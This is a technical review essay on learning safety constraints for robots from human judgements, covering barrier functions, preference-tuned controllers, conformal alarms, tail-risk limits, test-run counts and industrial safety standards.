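*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz et al., DeepMind, 2022) tested ReQueST in a 3D first-person task where the agent had to collect objects. Human contractors supplied all the data, both the safe recordings for the learned simulator and the feedback for the reward model. The resulting agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a scripted test because it shows that people can give useful judgements about scenes generated by the learned simulator. But the method learns a reward with no separate cost limit, and the agent still showed some unsafe behaviour.

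The learned simulator is the weak point. If its training data contain no accidents, its predictions are likely to be least accurate for accidents, where the labels matter most. The world model in Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing game often produced garbled images even though its training data included unsafe driving.

### Stopping the robot in time

Chirra and colleagues also cite two methods in which a person steps in to prevent an unsafe act. In the stop-feedback method of Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), the person ends the episode when the robot is about to do something unsafe, and the algorithm learns constraints from these stops. In an earlier method by Saunders and colleagues, the person takes control and guides the agent back to a safe state.

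When a person supervises the robot with a stop button, the number of violations depends on how quickly they react. If they take half a second to press the button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 50 centimetres. They also have to watch every step, and at 20 steps per second the 20 million steps of the Goal experiment would take about 280 hours. Bennett and colleagues reject constant supervision for that reason, and want people to answer questions only between episodes. A stop is also only the person's prediction that something bad was about to happen, so a nervous supervisor will teach the robot a stricter rule than a relaxed supervisor will.

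### What offline training avoids and what it postpones

Methods such as PreSa, SafeMIL and PREFINE learn from a fixed set of recordings, so the robot takes no actions, safe or unsafe, during training. But some robot had to take the unsafe actions in the recordings. The 50 unsafe trajectories in SafeMIL's Walker2d task had a total safety cost of about 16,000. Learning this way makes sense when the recordings already exist, for instance in a company's incident logs. If someone has to drive a robot into danger to make them, the unsafe acts still happen, only before training.

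Unsafe acts can also happen after training, when an offline policy is first run and may reach states that are missing from the recordings. If it behaves unsafely there, a purely offline method will keep making the same mistakes, whereas an online one would collect new labels and correct itself.

Tuning the settings can also cause violations. PreSa met the limit on the DroneRun task only at the strictest of the five values of δ that Gong and colleagues tried. An engineer who raised δ step by step through those values on a physical drone would have to fly four unsafe policies before finding the safe one.

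## What has been tried on real robots and with real people?

Most researchers who have used human judgements of safety on physical robots wrote the safety rule themselves and used people's answers only to adjust a few numbers in it. To reduce risk while trying settings one at a time, they relied on every available setting already being safe, for example by keeping a drone away from obstacles.

### A rule for every moment

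A control barrier function is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or above when the state is safe and below zero when it isn't. For a robot near an obstacle, h could be the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. The controller may only give commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach the obstacle at 2 metres per second when h is 1 metre, at 0.2 metres per second when h is 0.1, and not at all when h is 0. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in the safe region, provided that the model of its motion is exact and a permitted command always exists. Unlike a limit on cumulative cost, the rule applies at every moment, so a careful stretch can't make up for a dangerous one.

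A safety filter applies the rule to a controller that does not account for obstacles. The filter passes on each command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest command that does.

### Four numbers on a walking robot

Real robots follow commands imperfectly and misjudge where obstacles are. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, added a margin for each kind of error:

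ḣ − φg² − a − b‖v‖ ≥ −αh

Here v is the command (forward speed and turning rate), ‖v‖ is its size, and g measures how strongly a command can change h. φ accounts for errors in following commands, and a and b account for errors in the measured positions of obstacles. Raising α makes the robot less cautious, while raising φ, a or b makes it more cautious.

The theory gives worst-case values for a and b that guarantee safety. With those values, a simulated robot stayed safe but did not reach its goal. Cosner and colleagues therefore used a person's judgements to choose all four numbers. This gave up the guarantee, because the worst-case b was 0.485 and the search only allowed values up to 0.05.

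A four-legged Unitree A1 robot had to walk between obstacles to a goal, trying three settings in each round. The user compared the runs on performance and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and the algorithm fitted a single utility to both kinds of answer. It used the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary setting on the boundary between safe and unsafe. PbCRL treats labels the same way, but here the utility covers both performance and safety, and any unsafe setting ranks below every safe one. The procedure therefore finds a good setting for this task but does not learn a separate safety cost that could be used in another.

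The search covered 13,310 combinations. To learn from so few trials, the algorithm used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar utilities and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The algorithm proposed only settings whose estimated utility was at least half a standard deviation above the boundary, which corresponds to about a 69% chance of being safe. Cosner and colleagues defend this loose standard by arguing that any positive values of the four numbers give the robot some protection, so an unsafe setting is undesirable but not catastrophic.

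The table shows the setting that the user's answers favoured at each stage. The last column, calculated from the inequality, is the value of h at which a robot walking straight at an obstacle has to stop.

| Stage | Trials | α | φ | a | b | Stops at h = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| Laboratory | 21 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 m |
| Outdoors, on grass | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 m |

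The robot became bolder at every stage. The theory also bounds how far h can fall below zero when the robot follows commands imperfectly. For an error of size 1, the value that Cosner and colleagues plot, the bound is 0.10 metres with the laboratory setting and 0.50 metres with the outdoor one. The bolder setting may have been the right choice, but a person who watches nine walks without a disturbance has no reason to keep a margin for one.

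In simulation, with obstacle positions deliberately shifted by 10 centimetres, the favoured setting still caused minor safety violations. On hardware, the tuning stopped once the user was satisfied. Cosner and colleagues don't state how many people gave judgements, and they tested the final setting on other obstacle layouts without reporting counts. They also didn't compare it on hardware with a controller tuned by an expert. The study shows that 30 physical trials can find a setting somebody likes, but not that the setting is safer than one an engineer would have picked.

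### Judging a gait from inside it

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that walks for the person strapped into it, so the person judging it is also the one at risk. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used Atalante, an exoskeleton designed for people with paraplegia. The researchers varied step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches, which gave 1,750 possible gaits.

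After each gait, the wearer gave it one of four grades:

- "Very bad" meant that the wearer felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait.
- "Bad" meant that they disliked it but did not feel unsafe.
- "Neutral" meant that they would be willing to try it again.
- "Good" meant that they would happily walk that way for a long time.

The wearer could also say whether the gait was better than the previous one. The method fitted a single utility to all the answers, with three cut-offs between the grades. The lowest cut-off separates acceptable gaits from unacceptable ones, and the comparisons rank gaits that share a grade. Li, Tucker and colleagues expected the grades to be noisier than the comparisons, because the wearer must remember every earlier gait to grade consistently.

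Most safe-exploration methods exclude any option that might be unsafe. ROIAL was more permissive because it aimed to map the wearer's preferences across all tolerable gaits, and an occasional bad step was acceptable. It is unclear how permissive it was on the exoskeleton. The paper gives the caution setting as −0.45 for the main simulations, which requires about a two in three chance that a gait is acceptable, and as 0.45 for the exoskeleton, which requires only about one in three. One of the signs may be a misprint.

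Three people without disabilities each walked in 40 gaits. The first 30 were used to train the model and the last 10 to test it. Most predicted grades were within one grade of the wearer's answer, but on a four-grade scale, an error of one grade can turn "very bad" into "bad", which is the distinction that matters for safety. To spare the wearers, the test also left out every gait that the model predicted to be very bad. It could therefore show when the model wrongly predicted that a gait was acceptable, but not how many tolerable gaits the model had wrongly ruled out.

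All three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll or the least pelvic pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. A single cut-off for everyone would therefore have excluded the wrong gaits for at least one wearer. Li, Tucker and colleagues caution that firm conclusions would need trials with people who have paraplegia, and with more participants.

### Posing the danger by hand

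A person can also show a robot what is unsafe without letting it happen. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SECURE. A stationary robot arm holds a cup of coffee while the user moves their own arm around it to show which positions feel safe and which feel too close. The user does the same for the tilt of the cup.

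SECURE trains a neural network to serve as the barrier function h, using the loss

Σ max(−h, 0) over safe states + Σ max(h, 0) over near-dangerous states

which is zero when h has the right sign in every state. The network then acts as a shield. At each step the program samples a batch of actions from the robot's policy, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those that satisfy the barrier inequality. It uses their average, or the nearest safe action if the average is unsafe. When too few actions pass, it samples more widely.

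Because the user labels single states as safe or unsafe, SECURE avoids both the credit assignment problem and the missing constant. The user can also place examples right at the boundary. However, a pose doesn't include speed, so a user can show that a cup 20 centimetres from their face is too close, but not that a fast approach is worse than a slow one. The designer has to settle that by choosing α. Yang and colleagues also point out that users can't pose every danger, for example in driving.

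In the first physical test, the researchers themselves taught a robot arm to cut food with a knife while a person's arm was in the way. They ran each method ten times.

| Method | Finished the task | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 70% | 100% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 80% | 100% |
| SECURE | 90% | 0% |

This is a large effect, but with no dangerous runs in ten, the true rate could still be as high as about one in four.

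The second test had twelve participants who were not roboticists. In under an hour, each taught the robot to serve coffee and posed safe and unsafe states, which yielded 5,000 labelled states per person. Later, each participant fetched a book and looked up pages while the robot served the coffee, three times with each of four versions of the system. The versions differed in whether the policy and the barrier learned from that participant's data alone or from everyone's. The table gives the average ratings.

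| Policy data | Barrier data | Task (of 105) | Safety (of 42) | Perceived safety (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Everyone's | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Yang and colleagues highlight the third row, where the barrier is personal, but a personal barrier did worse than a shared one when the policy was also personal. None of the differences was statistically significant. One participant said that the personal barrier matched the comfort zone they had defined, and another felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face when it used the shared one. The study didn't test a version without a shield, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the shield made anyone safer or more comfortable.

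Yang and colleagues also report that SECURE performed strongly in simulation even with up to 50% of its labels flipped. This is hard to believe, because randomly flipping half the labels in a balanced dataset would remove all information about what is safe. If the flips were random, something other than the labels must have produced the good result.

### Pushing the arm the right way

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learned a constraint for a robot arm from physical corrections. The arm used model predictive control, planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first and then planning again. The constraint was a weighted sum of fixed features of the arm's position and orientation, and they learned the weights.

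When someone pushes the arm, the algorithm uses only the direction of the push. It discards every set of weights under which moving that way would have made the robot's plan worse, then continues with weights near the centre of those that remain. If no set of weights fits the pushes, it reports that the features can't express what the person wants.

Fifteen people, all new to the study, taught a Franka arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. Each had five attempts, with up to 15 corrections per attempt. They succeeded in 84% of attempts, using about seven corrections on average when they did. In two simulated games with the same people, the success rate was 89%, but successful attempts took about 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues suggest that the real robot needed fewer corrections because people in the room could see its motion better. They attribute its lower success rate to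 cautious or ineffective pushes by people who had never handled a robot, and to noise and delay in the recorded signals. Mistaken corrections were the main cause of failure across the studies.

An attempt counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink, so a robot could spill some water and still succeed. A constraint learned this way also covers only the places where people had to intervene. In the drone game, every target was above the gate the drone had to fly through, so the learned boundary matched the gate's top edge and missed the bottom. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the drone would fail if a new target were below the gate.

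### Hardware tests from 2025 and 2026

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv covered safety filters learned from human safe/unsafe labels and barrier functions tuned from human comparisons. They found only one clear case from these two years in which people's judgements supplied the constraint on a physical robot. There may be others, such as *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), which adds information about crashes to comparisons.

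In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a quadcopter's runs and stop each one that became unsafe. The program raises an alarm when the quadcopter's current state is too similar to a state where the person stopped a run. It sets the similarity threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

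Suppose a person has stopped 25 runs and the alarm may miss at most 20% of future errors. In the simplest version, the program measures the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts the 25 distances and uses the 21st as the alarm radius. On average over such datasets, the alarm will then go off in at least 80% of the runs the person would have stopped. With N stopped runs, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or about 4% here. Guaranteeing a 1% miss rate would take 99 stopped runs, which means more unsafe behaviour, even if only in simulation.

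The guarantee holds for the policy the person watched, flying in the same conditions. Once the alarm changes where the quadcopter flies, its remaining errors may be of a different kind. Feldman and colleagues also consider two people with different standards. If each person's alarm region misses the other's error states, the program can keep both regions and raise an alarm in either, which satisfies both people but causes more false alarms.

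One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided quadcopter towards a gate and stopped 45 of them. An alarm learned from these very simple judgements kept its miss rate below the chosen level on flights held back for testing. In the physical experiments, the alarm triggered a backup mode that steered the quadcopter back towards states from earlier safe flights. Feldman and colleagues report that this made the controller safer over 30 flights in six navigation tasks, which is a small test of about five flights per task.

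Other recent safety filters use neural networks on physical robots, but people's judgements of acceptability don't define the danger:

- In *AnySafe* (2025), a Franka arm sweeps small objects across a table while avoiding an outcome that the user specifies with an image. The training labels came from the objects' positions in camera images.
- In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a filter stops a person who controls the arm remotely from spilling an open bag of sweets, for instance by preventing them from jerking it upwards. A spill is a visible event, so there is little room for taste.
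- In *FAITH* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid regains its balance after a push while avoiding boxes. The boxes mark the protected region, and the physical demonstrations produced no safety statistics.

### Why the learned costs stay in simulation

The main experiments on costs learned from comparisons did not use physical robots. Li and colleagues tested PbCRL in simulators and on a language model. PreSa used human judges, but they watched a simulated car.

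One reason is the amount of data needed. PbCRL used 20,000 queries per task, and reinforcement learning then needs millions of steps with the learned cost function. The quadruped needed 120 trials, 90 of them simulated, because its user was choosing only four parameters. Engineers also have well-developed tools for problems with so few parameters. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews methods that tune a controller from people's comparisons of pairs of settings.

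Mistakes also have different consequences. If the quadruped's user gives a wrong label, the robot still has a filter that reacts to obstacles, but if a neural cost is wrong about an obstacle, there may be nothing else in the training objective to keep the robot away from it. SECURE is a partial exception, since it ran a neural barrier on a real arm. But it learned from thousands of labelled states, and the researchers had already chosen the position of the user's arm and the tilt of the cup as what mattered.

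That decision limits what we can learn from the hardware studies. The quadruped's barrier function uses only the robot's distance from each obstacle and the direction it is facing. If a user called a run unsafe because the robot startled a child, the algorithm could only change α, φ, a and b in response.

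## Are learned constraints conservative enough for a physical robot?

Nobody has yet shown that a constraint learned from human judgements is cautious enough to be the only protection for a person beside a robot. The constraint may limit the wrong quantity, the robot may reach states that nobody judged, and some of the judgements may be wrong. Each problem has a partial remedy, and testing the finished robot can catch some remaining errors. But the number of test runs needed grows very quickly as the acceptable rate of harm falls.

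### Rare disasters behind a good average

A robot can stay within a limit on its average cost and still cause serious harm in rare cases. If a delivery robot has a cost of 0 in 49 runs and a cost of 500 in the 50th, when it knocks someone down, its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 20.

A tail-risk constraint instead limits the average cost of the worst runs, usually measured as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of runs. With α at 10%, the worst five runs have an average cost of 100, so the policy is far over the limit. Any α below 50% would reject it. Limiting the probability of a bad run is weaker. If the designer accepts a cost above 20 in up to 5% of runs, this policy passes, and it would still pass if the one bad run had a cost of 50,000.

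Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build CVaR into a method that learns constraints from expert demonstrations. A network predicts the full distribution of future cost from each state, not only its average. It learns this distribution from the current step's cost plus the discounted future cost from the next state. A Lagrangian method then limits the tail of the predicted distribution. Xu and Liu still use the average for reward, so that excessive caution doesn't hurt performance. They also argue that human experts avoid risk, so a robot that considers only its average cost can't reproduce the experts' behavior.

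A tail limit can also help when a learned cost understates how bad the worst runs are. In the earlier example, runs with true costs of 0, 10 and 200 had learned scores of −6, −2 and 2, so their average of −2 met the learned limit of 0. The worst third averages 2, so a tail limit would reject the policy. This works less well when disasters are rare. If the 49 harmless runs each score −4 and the disaster scores 6, the worst 10% average −2 and the policy passes, although the true costs of the same five runs are five times the limit. With a compressed learned cost, α has to be about as small as the disaster rate, and estimating such a small tail takes many runs. If one run in 500 is a disaster, about 90% of 50-run batches will contain none.

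A per-state constraint requires every step to be acceptable, as with the barrier functions on the walking robot, so 49 good runs can't make up for a bad one. Lin and Brown use a rule of this kind, which forbids the robot from ever taking an unsafe action. In an appendix they consider costs that vary in size, and expect a crowd to agree only on forbidding steps whose cost is above some large value. A robot could obey that rule and still do a lot of moderate harm. If the value is 5, a run of 100 steps that each cost 4 is allowed, even though its total cost is 400. The robot would therefore need a limit on total cost as well. A per-state rule also needs a correct cost in every state the robot can reach, which is hard to learn from people.

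### States that nobody judged

PreSa learns from fixed recordings, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can do well on such recordings and still be unsafe in the states it reaches when it runs. In response, they offer a generalisation bound and conclude that a policy that passes their safety criterion in training will, "with high confidence, remain safe when deployed".

The bound doesn't show that learned constraints are conservative enough for a physical robot, because it covers only new segments from the same source as the recordings, and a deployed robot produces its own segments.

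Suppose a robot steers past a person, and a steering value of 0 takes it dangerously close while 1 takes it safely wide. Half of the recorded segments steer at 0 and are labelled "unsafe", and the other half steer at 1 and are labelled "safe". PreSa's policy network outputs one action for each state, and the imitation stage fits it to the average of the recordings, 0.5. The safety labels then push it towards 1. With 64-step segments, the settings that Gong and colleagues used for BulletGym, and no influence from task preferences, agreement with the labels reaches 95% when the robot steers at about 0.55. The lemma implies that agreement on fresh segments from the same source will be similar. But nobody recorded or judged steering at 0.55, so the bound does not show whether it takes the robot too close to the person.

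Real recordings contain more variety, so the gap will usually be smaller. But PreSa exceeded the cost limit on seven of 38 tasks even in the simulators that produced the recordings. The direct remedy is to collect new judgements of the policy's own runs, as RLSF and PbCRL do, although those runs will include unsafe acts.

A physical robot adds another shift, because it never moves exactly as its simulator predicts. Xu and Liu, in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification*, address this by training the robot against an opponent, a second policy that stands in for errors in the model of the robot's motion. The robot learns to stay safe despite the opponent, and the method then adjusts the constraint until the robot's behaviour matches the expert demonstrations. This should protect against errors the opponent can imitate, but probably not against others,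 such as a camera that fails in bright sunlight.

### Measuring what the cost model doesn't know

A cost network outputs a number for every state, even one unlike anything in its training data. Xu and Liu's 2024 method estimates how reliable that number is. Their network predicts the probability that a trajectory is allowed. They run it several times, randomly switching off a different part each time (a technique called dropout), and compare the predictions.

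Suppose four such versions judge a trajectory. If all four give it a 50% chance of being allowed, the trajectory is a borderline case, and more data of the same kind won't change that. If two versions give 99% and two give 1%, the average is also 50%, but the versions disagree because the training data don't settle the question. The measure that separates the two cases is

uncertainty = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers

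Entropy is 0.69 for a 50% answer and 0.06 for a 1% or 99% answer, so the uncertainty is 0 in the first case and about 0.63 in the second.

The method reduces this uncertainty in two ways. It trains one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on the robot's, then adds the trajectories they generate to the training data. It also adds a term that pushes the network's outputs towards 50% for trajectories outside the data, which probably makes the robot more cautious. A 100-step trajectory with a 50% chance of being allowed has a cost of about 0.007 per step, or 0.7 in total. That exceeds a limit close to zero, such as the one Anwar and colleagues used, but not a limit of 1.

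The generated trajectories could instead make the constraint less conservative. Each takes its label from the generator that made it, and no expert has checked it. If the expert generator produces a path through a dangerous state, the constraint network learns that the state is allowed and becomes less uncertain about it. Xu and Liu report that their method earned more reward without violations, and had fewer violations, than rival methods in simulated tasks with random dynamics. The method learned from demonstrations in those tests, so the results don't show how well it would work with human comparisons.

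A designer who cares more about safety than reward could instead use this measurement to add a cost wherever the versions disagree. The robot would then keep away from unfamiliar states until someone had judged them. This only helps if the network's uncertainty is high where its predictions are unreliable, and with neural networks it often isn't, as Chirra and colleagues noted.

### Choosing how cautious to be

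*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes expert demonstrations and a confidence level chosen by the user, such as 95%, and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. If there are too few demonstrations to reach that level, the user finds out and can collect more. This kind of caution is much more useful than RLSF's overestimation, which nobody can measure without the true cost.

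Safety labels allow something similar through conformal prediction, which Feldman and colleagues used to set the alarm on their quadcopter. Suppose a designer has a learned cost with a limit of 0 and holds back 49 runs that people called unsafe. The fifth lowest learned cost among these runs is −1.4. If she moves the limit from 0 to −1.4, a new unsafe run from the same source has at most a 5 in 50 chance, or 10%, of having a cost below the limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the cost model is, but a poor model needs a larger margin, which reduces the robot's reward.

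The condition that new runs come from the same source matters here too, because constrained training drifts towards behaviour whose danger the model underestimates. The designer would have to repeat the calculation with unsafe runs from the newest policy, and collecting 49 of them takes longer as the policy gets safer.

### What wrong labels do

All these remedies assume that the judgements are right. Lin and Brown tested their crowd method with a script that flipped preference labels at random. As the share of wrong labels rose, the robots became less safe, but their task reward hardly changed. An engineer who monitored only task reward on a real robot would therefore miss the problem.

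Something similar happened when Gong and colleagues flipped PreSa's safety labels. Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 1.49 |
| BallCircle | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| DroneRun | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.26 |
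| DroneCircle | 0.54 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 1.20 | 0.61 / 1.41 |

On three of the four tasks, reward rose as the safety labels got worse, because the wrong labels loosened the constraint. When up to 30% of the task preferences were flipped instead, cost never rose above 0.68 on any task, but reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18. Someone who has time to check only some of the answers should therefore check the safety labels.

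When most segments are unsafe, random labelling errors make the share of wrong "safe" labels higher than the overall error rate. At the strictest cost limit, 15,955 of the 20,000 BallRun segments were unsafe. Flipping 30% of the labels at random would mark about 4,790 unsafe segments as safe, while only about 2,830 safe segments would keep their label. Nearly two thirds of the segments labelled safe would then be unsafe. With 10% of labels flipped, the share would still be about 30%.

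Individual cells of the table are weak evidence, since the results come from only a few training runs. For example, a rival method that Gong and colleagues tested had a cost of 4.79 on BallRun with perfect labels and 0.04 with 10% of them wrong, but the wrong labels are very unlikely to have made it safer.

Real errors also differ from random flips because they can be shared across raters. Having several people judge the same run reduces random errors. If each of three people is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. More raters don't help when most people make the same mistake, such as missing brief contacts on video.

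There is little evidence on how consistently people judge robot safety. Two people rarely disagreed about unsafe clips in the racing game, but driving on grass is easy to see. Judging a robot arm that swings past someone's shoulder is probably more like judging the chatbot answers, where annotators disagreed on nearly one in five. There seems to be no comparable figure for robot arms. Lin and Brown, who used only scripted labels, call it an open question whether people's answers contain the shared safety rule that their method relies on. They also expect a larger crowd to include more people who break the rule.

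### A test that can refuse to return a policy

A different approach is to distrust training altogether and test what comes out of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents such a method, HC-RLHF, for language models. It belongs to a family called Seldonian algorithms, which a group led by Philip Thomas introduced in 2019. The user chooses a small probability δ, and the algorithm must not return an unsafe model more often than that. HC-RLHF has three steps:

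1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the model to be as helpful as possible while a pessimistic estimate of its cost stays under the limit. The estimate is the average learned cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The researchers inflate the multiple, because a model that trains repeatedly on the same prompts will look safer on them than it is.
3. It runs the trained model on the test set and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to an earlier model.

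With costs measured from the limit, the bound on m test runs is

average + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.7 for 95% confidence. Suppose a robot's test runs have an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 4. With 100 runs, the bound is about −0.3 and the policy passes. With 25 runs, the bound is about +0.4 and the algorithm returns nothing, although the average is the same. A lack of evidence counts against the policy, which is the right rule for a machine that can hurt people. None of the robot methods described so far includes such a step.

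The researchers report that HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability in tests on three small language models. Its safety guarantee would have limited meaning for a robot.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so a guarantee that the average learned cost is below a chosen number has no fixed relation to what people call harmful.

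Second, the test checks only the average cost, so it can miss a rare disaster. The policy that injures someone in one run out of 50 fails if 50 test runs include exactly one injury, because the costs then vary so much that the bound is about 7 above the limit. But there is a 36% chance that the 50 runs include no injury. Every cost is then 0, the bound is 20 below the limit, and the policy passes with apparent certainty. The t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples with rare large values. A very large sample doesn't help. With 1,000 runs and 20 injuries, the test correctly concludes that the average is within the limit and accepts the policy.

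### How many clean runs are enough?

Both limitations disappear if people judge the test runs themselves and we count the unsafe ones, but this takes many runs. Suppose 30 runs contain no violation. If the true violation rate were 10%, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so we can rule out a rate of 10% at 95% confidence, but not 9%. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n at this confidence level.

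| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |

A single violation during the test raises the last figure to about 47,000 runs. Any change to the policy restarts the count, because the earlier runs came from a different policy. The runs also have to resemble actual use, because 30,000 runs down an empty corridor are little evidence of how the robot will behave in one full of schoolchildren.

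The hardware studies at the top of this table are small. Cosner and colleagues' quadruped walked in 30 physical trials, and Feldman and colleagues' quadcopter made 30 flights. Even if all 30 runs in a study were safe, the true rate could still be one unsafe run in eleven. Simulation makes tens of thousands of runs practical, but a script then has to judge them, and the result may not hold for the physical robot.

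### What robot safety standards ask for

Industrial robots already have numerical standards for how reliable their safety functions must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions such as emergency stops and speed monitoring from performance level a to e by how often they may fail dangerously. Level d allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation and one in a million. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, made level d the default for a robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition states its requirements for these functions more explicitly.

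One violation in 10,000 one-minute runs, as in the bottom row of the table, is one in about 167 hours, which is 6,000 times the highest rate that level d allows. Showing a rate below one in a million hours by testing alone would take about three million hours without a violation. That is more than 340 years of continuous running for one robot, or over three years for a hundred robots.

The comparison is rough because the two numbers measure different things. The hourly rates in ISO 13849-1 mainly concern random component faults, such as a relay that sticks. Mistakes in design or software recur whenever the same situation does, and the standard controls them through rules on how engineers specify, write and check the system. A learned cost that ignores coffee cups is a mistake of this kind. The usual checks compare software with a written specification, but people turn to learned constraints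 because nobody could write one. More component testing would therefore not bring a cost network up to level d.

The standards also apply these rates only to the safety function. They don't limit how often the robot plans badly, as long as that function reliably stops it before it hurts anyone.

### The price of too much caution

One response to all of this is to make the learned constraint extremely strict, but PreSa's experiments show that this can reduce reward. In BallRun, raising its strictness setting δ from 0.55 to 0.65 reduced the cost from 1.94, well over the limit, to 0.43, and the reward from 0.35 to 0.22. At 0.95, the cost was 0.09 and the reward 0.19. The first increase was clearly worthwhile, but the later ones reduced the cost further than the limit required. In DroneCircle, only the strictest setting met the limit, and the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

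One method that Gong and colleagues compared with PreSa is an extreme case. It treats a segment as good only if it was both safe and preferred, and as bad otherwise. On the nine driving tasks, the car hardly drove, so this method had the lowest average cost of any method (0.09) but an average reward of zero.

Such a policy is useless, and it may be unsafe outside a simulator. A car that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind, and a robot that freezes in a corridor blocks the way out. Operators also tend to loosen or switch off safeguards that keep interrupting their work. A moderately strict constraint that people leave on may well prevent more injuries than a very strict one they bypass.

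### Putting the learned constraint above a certified layer

It is probably better to combine the learned constraint with a simple protective layer that engineers can specify and certify. The protective layer handles the dangers that engineers can write down. For example, it might stop the robot when a person comes within half a metre, or cap its speed and force. The learned constraint then shapes everything the robot does within those limits.

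Suppose the certified layer stops a delivery robot at 0.5 metres from a person, and people's judgements suggest that it should pass no closer than 1.2 metres. If the learned constraint is wrong by 0.4 metres, the robot passes at 0.8 metres, which annoys someone but is still outside the layer's 0.5-metre limit. Testing the learned constraint with 30 or 300 runs is reasonable here because it is used for comfort and good manners, while the certified layer is used to prevent injury.

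This only works if the learned part can make the robot more cautious but never less. But on Cosner and colleagues' quadruped, the user's answers loosened the safety filter itself, and a few good walks on grass shouldn't be enough to weaken the mechanism that protects people.

The division has limits too. Stopping is a safe response for a wheeled robot in a corridor, but a drone has to land somewhere and a humanoid that switches off will fall over. The layer also covers only dangers that somebody anticipated and a sensor can measure. If a robot carries hot coffee or startles a child at the top of the stairs, the distance rule may never trigger, leaving the learned constraint as the only protection. For dangers like these, a physical change may help more than better training. A lid on the cup prevents most burns from a spill, and testing it doesn't require 30,000 labelled runs.
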